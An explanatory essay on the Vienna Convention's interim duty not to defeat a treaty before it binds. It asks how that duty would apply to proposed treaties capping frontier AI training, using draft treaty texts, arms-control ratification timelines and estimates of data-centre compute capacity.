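# Interim restraint after signing an international AI treaty

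## Signing, ratifying and the duty in between

Most important treaties do not bind a state on the day its representative signs them. The government must first obtain whatever approval its constitution requires, ratify the treaty, and wait until enough other states have ratified it, which can take years. During that time the state does not have to carry out the treaty, but international law forbids acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of it, meaning what the treaty is for, judged from its text as a whole. This rule is in Article 18 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in which states codified how they make, interpret and end treaties. Lawyers call it the interim obligation, or interim duty.

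The duty would matter to any treaty limiting advanced AI. No treaty capping the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, was open for signature in early December 2026, though drafts exist. If governments signed one, their laboratories could keep training larger models while legislatures debated it, and other signatories would want to know whether that was legal. The answer would depend on a rule whose drafters were thinking of forts, tariffs and ceded territory.

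### From an agreed text to binding law

States sign a treaty once negotiators have settled the text. Bradley (2011) explains in *Treaty Signature* that the effect of signing depends on the treaty. A definitive signature binds the state at once and remains common in treaties between two states. A simple signature leaves the state to decide later whether to be bound, through ratification, and most modern multilateral treaties allow for this.

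Ratification is how a state tells the other states that it consents to be bound by a treaty, usually by depositing a document with a depositary such as the United Nations. People often confuse this with the parliamentary vote that comes before it. A state that did not sign in time can often join in a single step, called accession. Even after a state ratifies or accedes, the treaty may not yet bind anyone, because most treaties set a condition for entry into force, when the text becomes law for the states that have ratified it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, needed ratification by Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states. It opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970.

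The interval between a state's signature and the treaty's entry into force for that state is deliberate. When monarchs made treaties on their own authority, ratification did little more than confirm that the envoy had followed his instructions. The United States and revolutionary France changed this by reserving the right to decide after signature, and throughout the nineteenth century American diplomats had to keep reminding other governments that their signature was no promise to ratify. Many executives today also can't promise ratification when they sign. An American president can sign a treaty alone but needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present before ratifying it (or, for some agreements, a majority in both houses of Congress). Other governments want time to pass legislation or to see how the treaty is received at home. Bradley writes that, in the modern view, a simple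 signature creates no legal duty to ratify.

The Vienna Convention itself shows how a signatory differs from a party. The United States signed it on 24 April 1970 but has never ratified it, so it is a signatory. Britain signed four days earlier. It ratified on 25 June 1971, but the Convention did not enter into force until 27 January 1980; the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980) gives both dates on its cover. The United Nations text defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force, so Britain was not a party for the eight and a half years between those dates. China joined by accession on 3 September 1997, according to the list of parties at lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database. Newspapers tend to call all such states "signatories", and Bradley complains that this hides the difference between signing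 a treaty and being a party to it.

Under Article 28 of the Convention, a treaty also does not bind a party in relation to acts that took place before it entered into force for that party, unless the treaty shows a different intention. Some nineteenth-century governments, including the American one, treated ratification as taking effect from the date of signature, but states abandoned that idea in the twentieth century. So if a signatory does something in March that the treaty will prohibit from June, the treaty's prohibition will ordinarily not apply to that act, and only the interim duty can.

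### The two branches of Article 18

Article 18 has two branches. Branch (a) applies to a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification, and the duty lasts until the state has made clear that it does not intend to become a party. Branch (b) applies to a state that has consented to be bound but is waiting for the treaty to enter into force, and the duty lasts only so long as entry into force "is not unduly delayed". A state that signs and later ratifies therefore passes from (a) to (b) with no gap. On the facts above, the United States would fall under (a) and Britain in 1975 under (b). These examples are only illustrative, because the Convention applies only to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them, so Article 18 could not have applied to the Convention itself.

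The state must refrain from the same acts under both branches, and neither branch requires it to perform the treaty early. A 1935 Harvard research project, which tried to codify the law of treaties and became a forerunner of the Convention, stated that a signatory was "under no duty to perform the obligations stipulated" before ratifying. In 2007 the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the Convention, reported unanimous acceptance that branch (a) obliges a signatory only to avoid rendering the treaty inoperative, not to respect it. Bradley concludes that the duty does not extend even to the treaty's most important provisions. States that want early compliance have to agree on it separately, for example through provisional application under Article 25 of the Convention, which means applying a treaty before it enters into force.

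The rule requires little of states, but Jonas and Saunders, in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty*, understand it as a way to preserve the status quo while legislatures review a new treaty. On that account, a parliament that takes two years to decide should still be considering the same bargain its diplomats signed.

As a matter of treaty law, Article 18 binds the parties to the Vienna Convention, including China, Russia and the United Kingdom. France and India are not listed as parties. The duty falls on states, and whether it extends to the conduct of private companies within them is a separate, harder question.

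The United States is a harder case because the duty binds it, if at all, only as customary international law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation and that bind them without a treaty. ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a judges' handbook from the American Society of International Law, reproduces a State Department statement that "many of the provisions" of the Convention are custom, which leaves open whether Article 18 is one of them. American officials have at times suggested that it is, and several commentators agree, though others thought the article went beyond existing practice when states adopted it in 1969.

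### Three readings of "defeat"

What the duty forbids then depends on the meaning of "defeat", which the Convention does not define. Gragl and Fitzmaurice (2019), in *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, call the article one of the Convention's most opaque provisions and find the consequences of a breach no clearer than its conditions. There is almost no state practice to draw on. In the case the Commission cited when it drafted the article, a 1926 dispute between Germany and Poland over property in Upper Silesia, the court declined to decide what signatories owe each other because it found that Germany's sale of the property would have been lawful even after ratification. Lawyers have proposed several tests, and three readings cover most of them.

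On the narrowest reading, an act defeats a treaty when it makes later performance impossible or pointless. Suppose a treaty obliges a state to return works of art taken from its neighbour, and the state destroys them before ratifying. The treaty can still enter into force, but nobody can perform it. The Italian jurist Roberto Ago gave this example in the Commission's debates of 1965, and the Harvard project had a similar one thirty years earlier. Bradley's own formula is a little wider. He asks whether the signatory has substantially reduced either its ability to comply after ratification or other states' ability to benefit from the treaty.

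This impossibility reading works well when states exchange things such as land, property or access to a river, but badly for treaties that set general standards of conduct. In *How to defeat a treaty's object and purpose pending entry into force* (2001), Klabbers imagines a state that joins a convention against arbitrary detention and goes on detaining people arbitrarily until the convention takes effect. Its conduct does not make the convention pointless and, if anything, shows why the convention is needed. Klabbers also mentions Angola, which was heavily criticised for continuing to use landmines after it had signed the treaty banning them. He argues that, on an ordinary reading of Article 18, such conduct is not a violation.

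A second approach is to ask whether the state acted in bad faith. Hersch Lauterpacht, one of the four jurists who successively led the Commission's work on the Convention, described the duty in 1953 as forbidding action in bad faith "deliberately aimed at depriving the other party of the benefits" it legitimately hoped for. Bad faith is hard to prove, because governments seldom record that they acted in order to cheat. Klabbers therefore proposes a test of manifest intent, which relies on the intention that the conduct itself displays and requires no evidence of ministers' private thoughts. Klabbers gives an example based on *Opel Austria*, a case that a European Community court decided in 1997. About a week before a free trade agreement prohibiting all new tariffs enters into force, a state that has ratified it raises a tariff on goods from one of its future partners, harming a particular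 producer there. The state could remove the tariff within days, so it can still perform the agreement, but the timing and the target make an innocent explanation hard to believe.

The remaining reading judges a state's conduct by what the other signatories could legitimately expect when they signed. In the same 1965 debates, the Polish jurist Manfred Lachs gave the example of a group of countries that sign a treaty to reduce their armed forces, one of which then enlarges its forces before ratifying. Lachs thought this would break an obligation not to invalidate "the basic presumption of the agreement". The enlarged army could still shrink later, and its government may have had an honest military reason for the increase, but the others had agreed on the assumption that everyone would be cutting from roughly their existing forces. An arbitral tribunal came close to this view in *Megalidis v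 Turkey* (1928), where Turkey had seized a Greek national's property after signing a peace treaty with Greece but before the treaty took effect. The tribunal held the seizure invalid because signatories had to do nothing that "might impair the operation of its clauses". This is the most favourable precedent for a broad duty, but Turkey had become a party by the time of the ruling, and the seizure may have been unlawful on other grounds.

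The readings can give different answers on the same facts. Another of Klabbers's hypothetical states signs a disarmament convention, plans to ratify it as soon as it can, and meanwhile keeps buying the weapons that the convention will ban. On the impossibility reading there is no breach, since the state can scrap the weapons once the treaty binds it. On the intent reading much depends on whether the state is buying under an old contract or rushing to stock up before the ban takes effect. On the expectations reading, what the other signatories knew matters. They can hardly say that the buying betrayed them if it was public and steady when they signed, but they can make Lachs's complaint if it doubled the month after.

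The drafting history tends to support the narrow reading, and Bradley relies on it to argue that the duty covers only acts that substantially undo the bargain. The old examples fit that reading less well. The Harvard list includes a state that fortifies a frontier it has agreed to leave unfortified, and one that raises tariffs after agreeing to lower them. Both acts can be reversed, so neither makes performance impossible. The project's own wording covered action that would make performance "impossible or more difficult", and "more difficult" covers many more acts. Klabbers finds both the subjective-intent and the legitimate-expectations tests inadequate and proposes manifest intent instead, but concedes that there is little practice or case law behind any of them. Government lawyers could defend any of the three readings in good conscience, and those working for rival governments would probably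 choose different ones.

### How the duty ends

A signatory can end its duty under branch (a) by making clear that it will not become a party. Article 18 requires no reasons and sets no notice period. The best-known example is the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. The United States signed it in December 2000. In May 2002 a new administration wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party and accordingly had no legal obligations arising from its signature. Bradley suggests that Washington did this because it was planning agreements with individual states not to hand over American personnel to the court, and may have feared that others would see those agreements as an attempt to defeat the treaty. Commentators called the move "unsigning", although the UN still lists the United States as a signatory, with a footnote about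 the letter. The move appears to have complied with Article 18. Russia did much the same in 2009 with the Energy Charter Treaty, which it had signed in 1994.

Silence is harder to interpret, because a long delay in ratifying proves little about what a government intends. The United States signed the Genocide Convention in 1948 and ratified it forty years later. Rydberg (2024), in *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, accepts that conduct alone can signal a decision not to become a party, but only in very narrow circumstances and when the conduct is open and unambiguous. Bradley has suggested a time limit on the legal effect of a signature, so that other states would know when to stop relying on it, but the Vienna Convention sets no such limit.

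Under branch (b) the duty also lapses if entry into force is "unduly delayed", which is again undefined. The obvious candidate is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in September 1996, which cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, as a footnote in the United Nations' *Treaties Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) confirms. A state that ratified it in the 1990s could reasonably argue that it has waited long enough. The text limits undue delay to branch (b), but the American Law Institute's influential restatement of US foreign relations law applies the same limit to states that have only signed. A state may also withdraw its ratification before the treaty takes effect for it, as Malaysia did with the Rome Statute in May 2019, a few weeks before it would have been bound.

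### The AI terms

Applying any of this to AI requires a few technical terms. A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A run's size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A training cap is a treaty limit on how many FLOP a run may use. Compute is the capacity to do this arithmetic, which in practice means specialised chips and the data centres that house them. It is often measured in H100-equivalents, each being the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take one chip more than 300 years and 10,000 chips less than twelve days, though it would take longer in practice because real chips fall well short of their top speed. A large stock of chips therefore matters to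 a treaty even while it is idle, because it determines how quickly its owner could carry out a prohibited run. An open-weight release is the publication of a model's parameters, also called its weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer can later take down the files but cannot recall copies that other people have made.

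## What AI treaties and drafts aim at, and what they say about the time before they bind

A signatory's interim duty protects the object and purpose of a particular treaty, so what it would forbid in AI depends on the treaty's purpose. Researchers outside government have drafted several treaties that would cap the training of AI models. No government has adopted one, and the drafters expected negotiators to change the numerical limits, but these texts are the best available guide to what a signatory would have agreed to. The AI treaties that states have signed contain no such caps.

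The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. It has fifteen articles, a commentary on each, and appendices on what governments could do beforehand. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is an earlier and shorter text, with the United Nations as depositary. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty of its own, though only in outline.

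### What the drafts are for

Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, usually means AI far better than people at all intellectual work, but Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Under Article I of their draft, each party promises not to develop or deploy ASI and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. The promise also covers activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement", because nobody knows how much further progress would produce ASI.

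The more broadly a lawyer reads the treaty's purpose, the more acts before ratification could defeat it. If the purpose is only to prevent superintelligence, very few acts could. A signatory that trains one more model like those already in use does not create superintelligence, so the treaty can still prevent it. But if the purpose is also to halt the approach to superintelligence, each larger model uses up part of a safety margin of unknown size.

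The draft's wording favours the wider purpose. Its preamble refers to measures to prevent the "advancement of artificial intelligence capabilities", and Article II links the caps to the aim by requiring the parties to assume that a developer who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. A state accusing a signatory would surely cite that assumption. It would not settle the matter, because the assumption applies to development "in violation of the limits", and a state cannot violate limits that do not yet bind it. A wide purpose would not turn the caps into early obligations either, since the interim duty never requires a signatory to perform the treaty early.

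Miotti's preamble similarly aims to prevent anyone from creating human-level AI or superintelligence until the international community is confident that it can control them. It also aims to end "race dynamics" between countries and between companies. This second aim is easier to violate before ratification, because a government that signs and then urges its laboratories to hurry is racing even if none of their models comes near human level. But preambles contain many large ambitions, and if every one counted as part of the object and purpose, signatories would have little freedom left.

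The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend has the more modest aim of ensuring that somebody competent checks large models. National AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) would examine each model above a certain amount of training computation during its development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to pause the work. A very large training run is therefore compatible with the treaty's aim if the model passes. Before entry into force, the institutes would have no authority under the treaty to make such a finding, so the condition for a pause could not be met.

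The outline is ambiguous about what happens when the institutes are unsure. It says they "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that the developer has to satisfy them. Yet the developer has to pause only once the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. If the treaty put the burden of proof on developers, a signatory that let a company train a huge model and refuse all testing would arguably frustrate the treaty's purpose. If the burden lay with the institutes, the signatory could answer that nobody had shown the model to be dangerous. That would often be true, because the tests are weak evidence in either direction. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

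Scher and colleagues cover training, chips, research and inspections in one text for illustration, but they expect governments to divide these among several agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons. Each agreement would then have its own object and purpose. If a state had signed only an agreement to declare its chips, it could train an enormous model on chips it was ready to declare, and it would be hard to say that this defeated the agreement's object and purpose.

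### The caps

Article IV of the Scher draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft's technical body could allow exceptions, including runs above 10^24 FLOP, for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing.

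The authors deliberately set the main cap low. They wanted a margin below the scale they thought dangerous, and they expected better methods to make models of a given size more capable over time. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and the authors counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025.

This fits poorly with the interim duty. According to Jonas and Saunders, the duty preserves the status quo while legislatures decide. But the status quo in AI is already above the cap, so a signatory whose companies carried on as usual would be doing what the treaty will prohibit. A cap set somewhat above the largest existing models would be easier to protect during the interval, because a company would have to do something new to exceed it. It would also permit much more capable models, which is why the proposed cap is lower.

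Miotti's main cap is also 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21, but the two drafts count operations differently. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues count either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the total number of operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. Developers often train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers because it is faster, and under Miotti's definition a government could dispute how many of those operations count. The dispute would matter because one side would be accusing the other of crossing a threshold.

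Other proposals set different thresholds. In the survey by Scholefield and colleagues, thresholds for regulation range from Miotti's 10^21 FLOP to the campaign group PauseAI's 10^25. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed 10^24. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban any above 2.5 × 10^25. Scholefield and colleagues propose no figure of their own and would have the safety institutes set and revise one. Until the institutes set one, a signatory could not know which of its companies' projects the treaty would cover.

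Even a cap written into the treaty might change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. Their draft lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China agree to keep it. Miotti has the parties meet at least once a year to review the main cap, and expects it to fall. A cap that the parties can change without amending the treaty looks more like a means to the treaty's object and purpose than part of it. That weakens any argument that crossing the cap before the treaty binds would alone defeat that object and purpose.

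### Chips and research

Limits on training are hard to check unless inspectors know where the chips are. Article V of the Scher draft covers any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party would have to find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities or declare their current locations, and submit a register listing every chip. Owners could keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work. The draft sets the threshold at 16 because a cluster of that size, even running efficiently, would need about two years to reach the draft's main cap on training, and because few private individuals own that much hardware.

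The same article forbids parties to conceal chips or to split up clusters so that they fall below the limit. The prohibition would bind only parties, so a signatory that quietly dispersed its chips before ratifying would not breach Article V. It would still damage other states' ability to verify compliance, and the preamble recognises that the agreement's stability depends on verification. Concealment is probably the easiest of the conduct the draft covers to describe as an attack on its purpose. A government might want a larger model for medicine or trade, but it is harder to think of an innocent reason for hiding a data centre from other states after agreeing with them to count such facilities.

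Article VIII sets no numerical limits. It restricts research that would greatly reduce the computation needed for powerful AI, make training possible outside monitored facilities, or improve AI chips. Research published before the treaty binds could do permanent damage, because no later treaty can withdraw knowledge of a more efficient training method. The proposal treats the research limits as necessary because developers could otherwise get around the caps by using better methods. But governments seldom control what their scientists discover, and the line between restricted and permitted research would depend on classifications that the technical body has not yet made. It would be difficult to accuse a signatory of defeating the treaty by allowing research that nobody had yet classified.

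### Models that already exist

Whether a state gains by training models quickly before a treaty becomes binding depends largely on how the treaty treats older models. Under the Scher draft, people may keep and run them but may not train them much further. Any training of a model created before entry into force counts as post-training, meaning training that follows a model's first and usually largest run. The cap for a post-training run is 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the cap for a main run. The draft treats use and further training differently because developers have published the weights of many of these models, so governments could not stop people from using them but could still prevent large modifications.

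New models stop qualifying for the exemption when the treaty enters into force. A model that a laboratory finishes the day before would get the same treatment as one from 2024. This gives companies a reason to complete their largest projects between signing and entry into force. It also gives a signatory's lawyers an argument, since the text plainly allows for models above the cap that predate the treaty. The notes on the article say that many of these older models will probably exceed the main cap, but do not mention the incentive to add more.

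The paper argues that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards controlling training would not be enough. Inspectors would also have to control inference, the running of a finished model, which requires far more invasive measures. In August 2025, the paper judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. It warned that if capabilities kept growing before an agreement took effect, checking what models were doing would become harder and might become impossible. On that reasoning, a laboratory could finish one sufficiently capable model during the interval, never train another, and still leave the parties with a treaty that no longer works. This is the draft's strongest support for the view that conduct before ratification can defeat the treaty's purpose.

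Miotti's draft would require each party to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the main cap, whatever their age. This would remove most of the reward for racing, because a state that ratified would have to give up whatever its laboratories had rushed to finish. But it would also outlaw the leading models that companies and governments use every day, and no state could collect all the copies of an open-weight model. A legislature might therefore take longer to ratify, or refuse. The Scher draft treats old models more generously, which makes it easier to accept but also easier to exploit.

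### How the drafts would take effect

Scher and colleagues attach several deadlines to their draft treaty's entry into force, but none of its fifteen articles sets out how it would enter into force, and none covers signature or ratification. They modelled their preamble on that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but did not copy that treaty's rule on how many states must ratify, or which ones. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier and differently organised version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a disclaimer that its authors are not well versed in international law.

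Negotiators would no doubt fill the gap, but their choice would determine whether there was any interval between signature and entry into force, and how long it lasted. If they made signature binding, there would be no interval for Article 18 to cover. If they provided for ratification but didn't say when the treaty enters into force, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention would apply by default, and the treaty would enter into force once all the negotiating states had consented to be bound. An agreement negotiated by the United States and China alone would then need two ratifications, while one negotiated by a hundred states would have to wait for the slowest of them to ratify.

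The draft is harsh on states outside it, including signatories that have not ratified. Parties would normally refuse to sell such states AI chips or the machines for making them. Article XII would also authorise "Protective Actions" against any state working towards superintelligence, whether or not it is a party, including cyber operations and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. (A treaty cannot remove a non-party's rights under the United Nations Charter, so the legality of such strikes would be doubtful.) Once the two leading powers had ratified, other signatories would therefore have strong reasons, largely unrelated to Article 18, to ratify quickly.

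Leaving would also be harder for a party than for a state that had only signed. A party to the Scher draft would have to give twelve months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it left. A state that had only signed could keep its clusters and end its interim duty with a letter, as the United States did with the Rome Statute.

The paper offers measures for the time before entry into force only in its appendices. One recommends that governments begin at once to track where AI chips are, set up hotlines between Washington and Beijing, and share the locations of large data centres. It also advises governments to avoid actions that would make an agreement more difficult, "like building covert data centers". Another appendix describes a hypothetical path by which the two governments might move in stages from declarations to a treaty. In the second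 stage, they would notify each other before major training runs and model deployments above agreed thresholds. A ban on training above the main cap would be negotiated in the third stage and take effect in the fourth. None of the stages includes a freeze that begins with signature.

The most specific expectations concern chips. Scher and colleagues say that authorities should already be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement enters into force, with particular attention to those above 10,000. Authorities should also prepare facilities to receive relocated chips, install tamper-proof cameras and train inspectors. AI companies could add security equipment early, so that inspectors would only have to check it. The agreement's timetable depends on this early work, because the parties would begin monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first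 day and every cluster above 1,000 within ten days.

These preparations are sensible advice, but Article 18 would not make them obligations. A government that fails to count its data centres has only neglected to prepare, whereas building a hidden one is an act that might breach the duty, depending on how "defeat" is read. Negotiators who wanted all signatories to start counting chips immediately would have to write that in as a separate commitment.

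Of these drafters, only Miotti supplies ordinary final clauses. All states could sign until the treaty entered into force, and signature would be subject to ratification, acceptance or approval. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second state deposited its ratification. For each state that joined later, it would take effect on the thirtieth day after that state's deposit. The text contains no commitment about what signatories do before the treaty binds them.

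The requirement of two ratifications is so low that any two states could bring the treaty into force, including two with no AI industry, but it would bind only them. This would let the treaty start sooner without shortening the debate in any legislature that mattered. The United States, having signed, would not be bound until thirty days after it ratified, however many other states had already done so. Nearly all of the time between its signing and being bound would therefore fall under branch (a) of Article 18, which applies before ratification. The limit on "unduly delayed" entry into force under branch (b) would hardly matter, because a state that had ratified would wait only weeks once the treaty had its second ratification.

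A treaty like the one Scholefield and colleagues recommend would need both the United States and China as parties to be effective. They propose no entry-into-force rule that would secure this. If negotiators made both ratifications a condition, neither country would have to restrain itself while the other stayed free, but either could keep the treaty from entering into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which requires ratification by 44 named states, opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force because some of those states have not ratified it.

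### What states have signed so far

The first legally binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed that day. Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026).

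Ratification has been slow. The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of Council of Europe ministers in Chișinău, Moldova. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page still showed no other ratification. It listed twenty states that had signed but not ratified, including Canada, Japan, Israel and Ukraine but not China. Eunews reported that the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The European Union is not a member, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from states that are. Even if all four had arrived at the end of October, the convention could not have entered into force before February 2027.

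The treaty therefore has signatories that it does not yet bind, and the first of them had been in that position for more than two years by December 2026. Britain, as a party to the Vienna Convention, owes the duty under branch (a). The European Union is now in the situation branch (b) describes, but it owes the duty only under customary law, because only states can join the Vienna Convention.

It is much less clear what signatories could do to defeat the convention, which aims to make the use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no limit on computation, so a signatory's companies could train models a thousand times larger than the Scher draft would allow without conflicting with the convention. If a signatory's police adopted a face-recognition system that regularly led to the arrest of innocent people, that would conflict with the convention's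 aim, but it resembles Klabbers's case of the state that goes on detaining people arbitrarily after signing a treaty against it. The government could stop on the day the convention bound it, and in the meantime no other signatory would be less able to protect its own citizens, so by Bradley's test nothing would have changed. A signatory might come closer to defeating the convention by destroying the records that people need to challenge AI decisions about them, because it could not restore those records after ratifying.

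Under a cap, by contrast, each state gives up something in return for the others doing the same. If one state uses the time before the treaty binds to build a model far ahead of the others', they may ratify and find that they have promised to stay behind. The other signatories bear the loss, as in the old examples of the fortified frontier and the enlarged army.

The other recent treaty is the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 states signed in July 2026, a year after China proposed the body. It too sets no training cap. Those states owe an interim duty only if they signed subject to ratification, since a definitive signature would have bound them at once. That duty would protect the founding of the organisation. A signatory could perhaps defeat that purpose by preventing the organisation from starting work, but not by training a large model. A host government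 might do so, for example, if it promised the organisation a headquarters and then gave the building to someone else.

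## How much AI development fits into the interval

Nobody knows how long an AI treaty would take to bind its signatories, but arms control treaties give a range. The dates below are for six of them.

| Treaty | Signed or opened for signature | Entered into force | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (medium-range missiles) | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | just under 6 months |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 10 months |
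| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 20 months |
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | 3 years 4 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 24 September 1996 | not in force | more than 30 years so far |

The INF Treaty and New START each needed only two ratifications. START I also needed only two at first, but the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it, leaving its weapons in four countries that all had to accept the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention was slow partly because its text required 65 ratifications followed by a 180-day wait, and at least two years from the day it opened for signature. The interval was longer for some signatories. Russia signed on the first day but ratified only in November 1997, almost five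 years later.

Ten months would be an optimistic guess even for a treaty between only the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, another nuclear arms treaty, in June 1979, but it never entered into force.

### What existing chips could do

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is large but no longer exceptional. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei in northern China had about 130,000 in January 2026. At full use, a cluster of 100,000 does about 10^20 operations a second, so it would reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in the Scher and Miotti drafts in 10,000 seconds, or about two hours and 47 minutes. At that rate, it could do 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), which is about 780 times the cap.

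Real clusters run below full capacity, and Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation when they estimate training costs. At that rate the cluster would reach the cap in five and a half hours and could do about 390 times the capped amount of computation in 90 days. Even at 30% it would pass the cap in a little over nine hours. Number format matters about as much as utilisation. The figure of 10^15 operations a second is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 can do roughly twice as many 8-bit operations. Under the Scher draft's counting rule, a developer training in 8-bit could hit the cap in about half the time.

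The largest known site in 2026, owned by SpaceXAI in Memphis, Tennessee, is more than ten times bigger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts its capacity in August at about 1.11 million H100-equivalents. At half utilization, it would reach the cap in 30 minutes and do about 4,300 times that much computation in 90 days. By November, the estimate for the largest site had risen to 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A site that size would reach the cap in 22 minutes at the same utilization.

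Many existing models already exceed the cap, so a better yardstick is the largest training run on public record. Epoch AI identifies this as Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The 100,000-chip cluster at half utilization would need 116 days to match it, well within an interval as short as the INF Treaty's. Colossus 2, at its August size, would need ten and a half days. Even with no added chips, it could do nearly thirty times Grok 4's training computation in the ten months that New START took to enter into force.

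These are upper limits set by the hardware. Colossus 2 also serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and its owner would have to turn such customers away to give one training run the whole site. Developers also need time to prepare data and run smaller trials first. But a company that had done this work before its government signed the treaty could start the main run the day after signing.

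### How fast capacity grows

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that pace, it would slightly more than double over an interval like the INF Treaty's, almost quadruple over one like New START's, and grow a thousandfold over the four years and three months of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The last figure extrapolates the trend and is hardly a forecast, since a training run a thousand times the size of Grok 4's would need about forty sites like Colossus 2 working together for nine months. Part of the past growth also came from longer training runs. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to extend runs beyond about nine months, and it expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027.

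New data centres take longer to build than new models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a site drawing a gigawatt, enough power for about a million American homes, takes around 2.1 years to build, with a range of 1 to 3.6 years. This counts from the first visible land clearing to the first gigawatt. The estimates rest largely on permits and satellite images of cooling equipment. Epoch AI warns that a site's true cooling capacity could be half or twice the modelled figure, although the estimates have been much closer where other evidence was available.

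The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, and it was slightly optimistic. Contractors began clearing land at the end of February 2025. According to Epoch AI, the computing equipment could draw 490 megawatts in early April 2026 and 946 megawatts by the middle of June. A whole facility draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, so the site must have passed a gigawatt between those dates, 13 to 15 months after work began. But its first 278,000 H100-equivalents were running by October 2025, less than eight months after the clearing began.

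Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses data center construction times to estimate how much notice a party should give before leaving a treaty that caps training. If a country outside the treaty that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data center for them, the parties need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. Finke cites Epoch AI's figures of 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site and about four months for the fastest large facility completed so far, and recommends four months' notice. That is relatively short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke adds that the notice period could be longer if the parties could reliably detect such a buildup early.

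The four-month record matches *Our gigafactory*, xAI's account of building the first Colossus in 2024, also in Memphis. xAI put 100,000 chips into a disused factory in 122 days, then doubled the number in another 92. Training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived.

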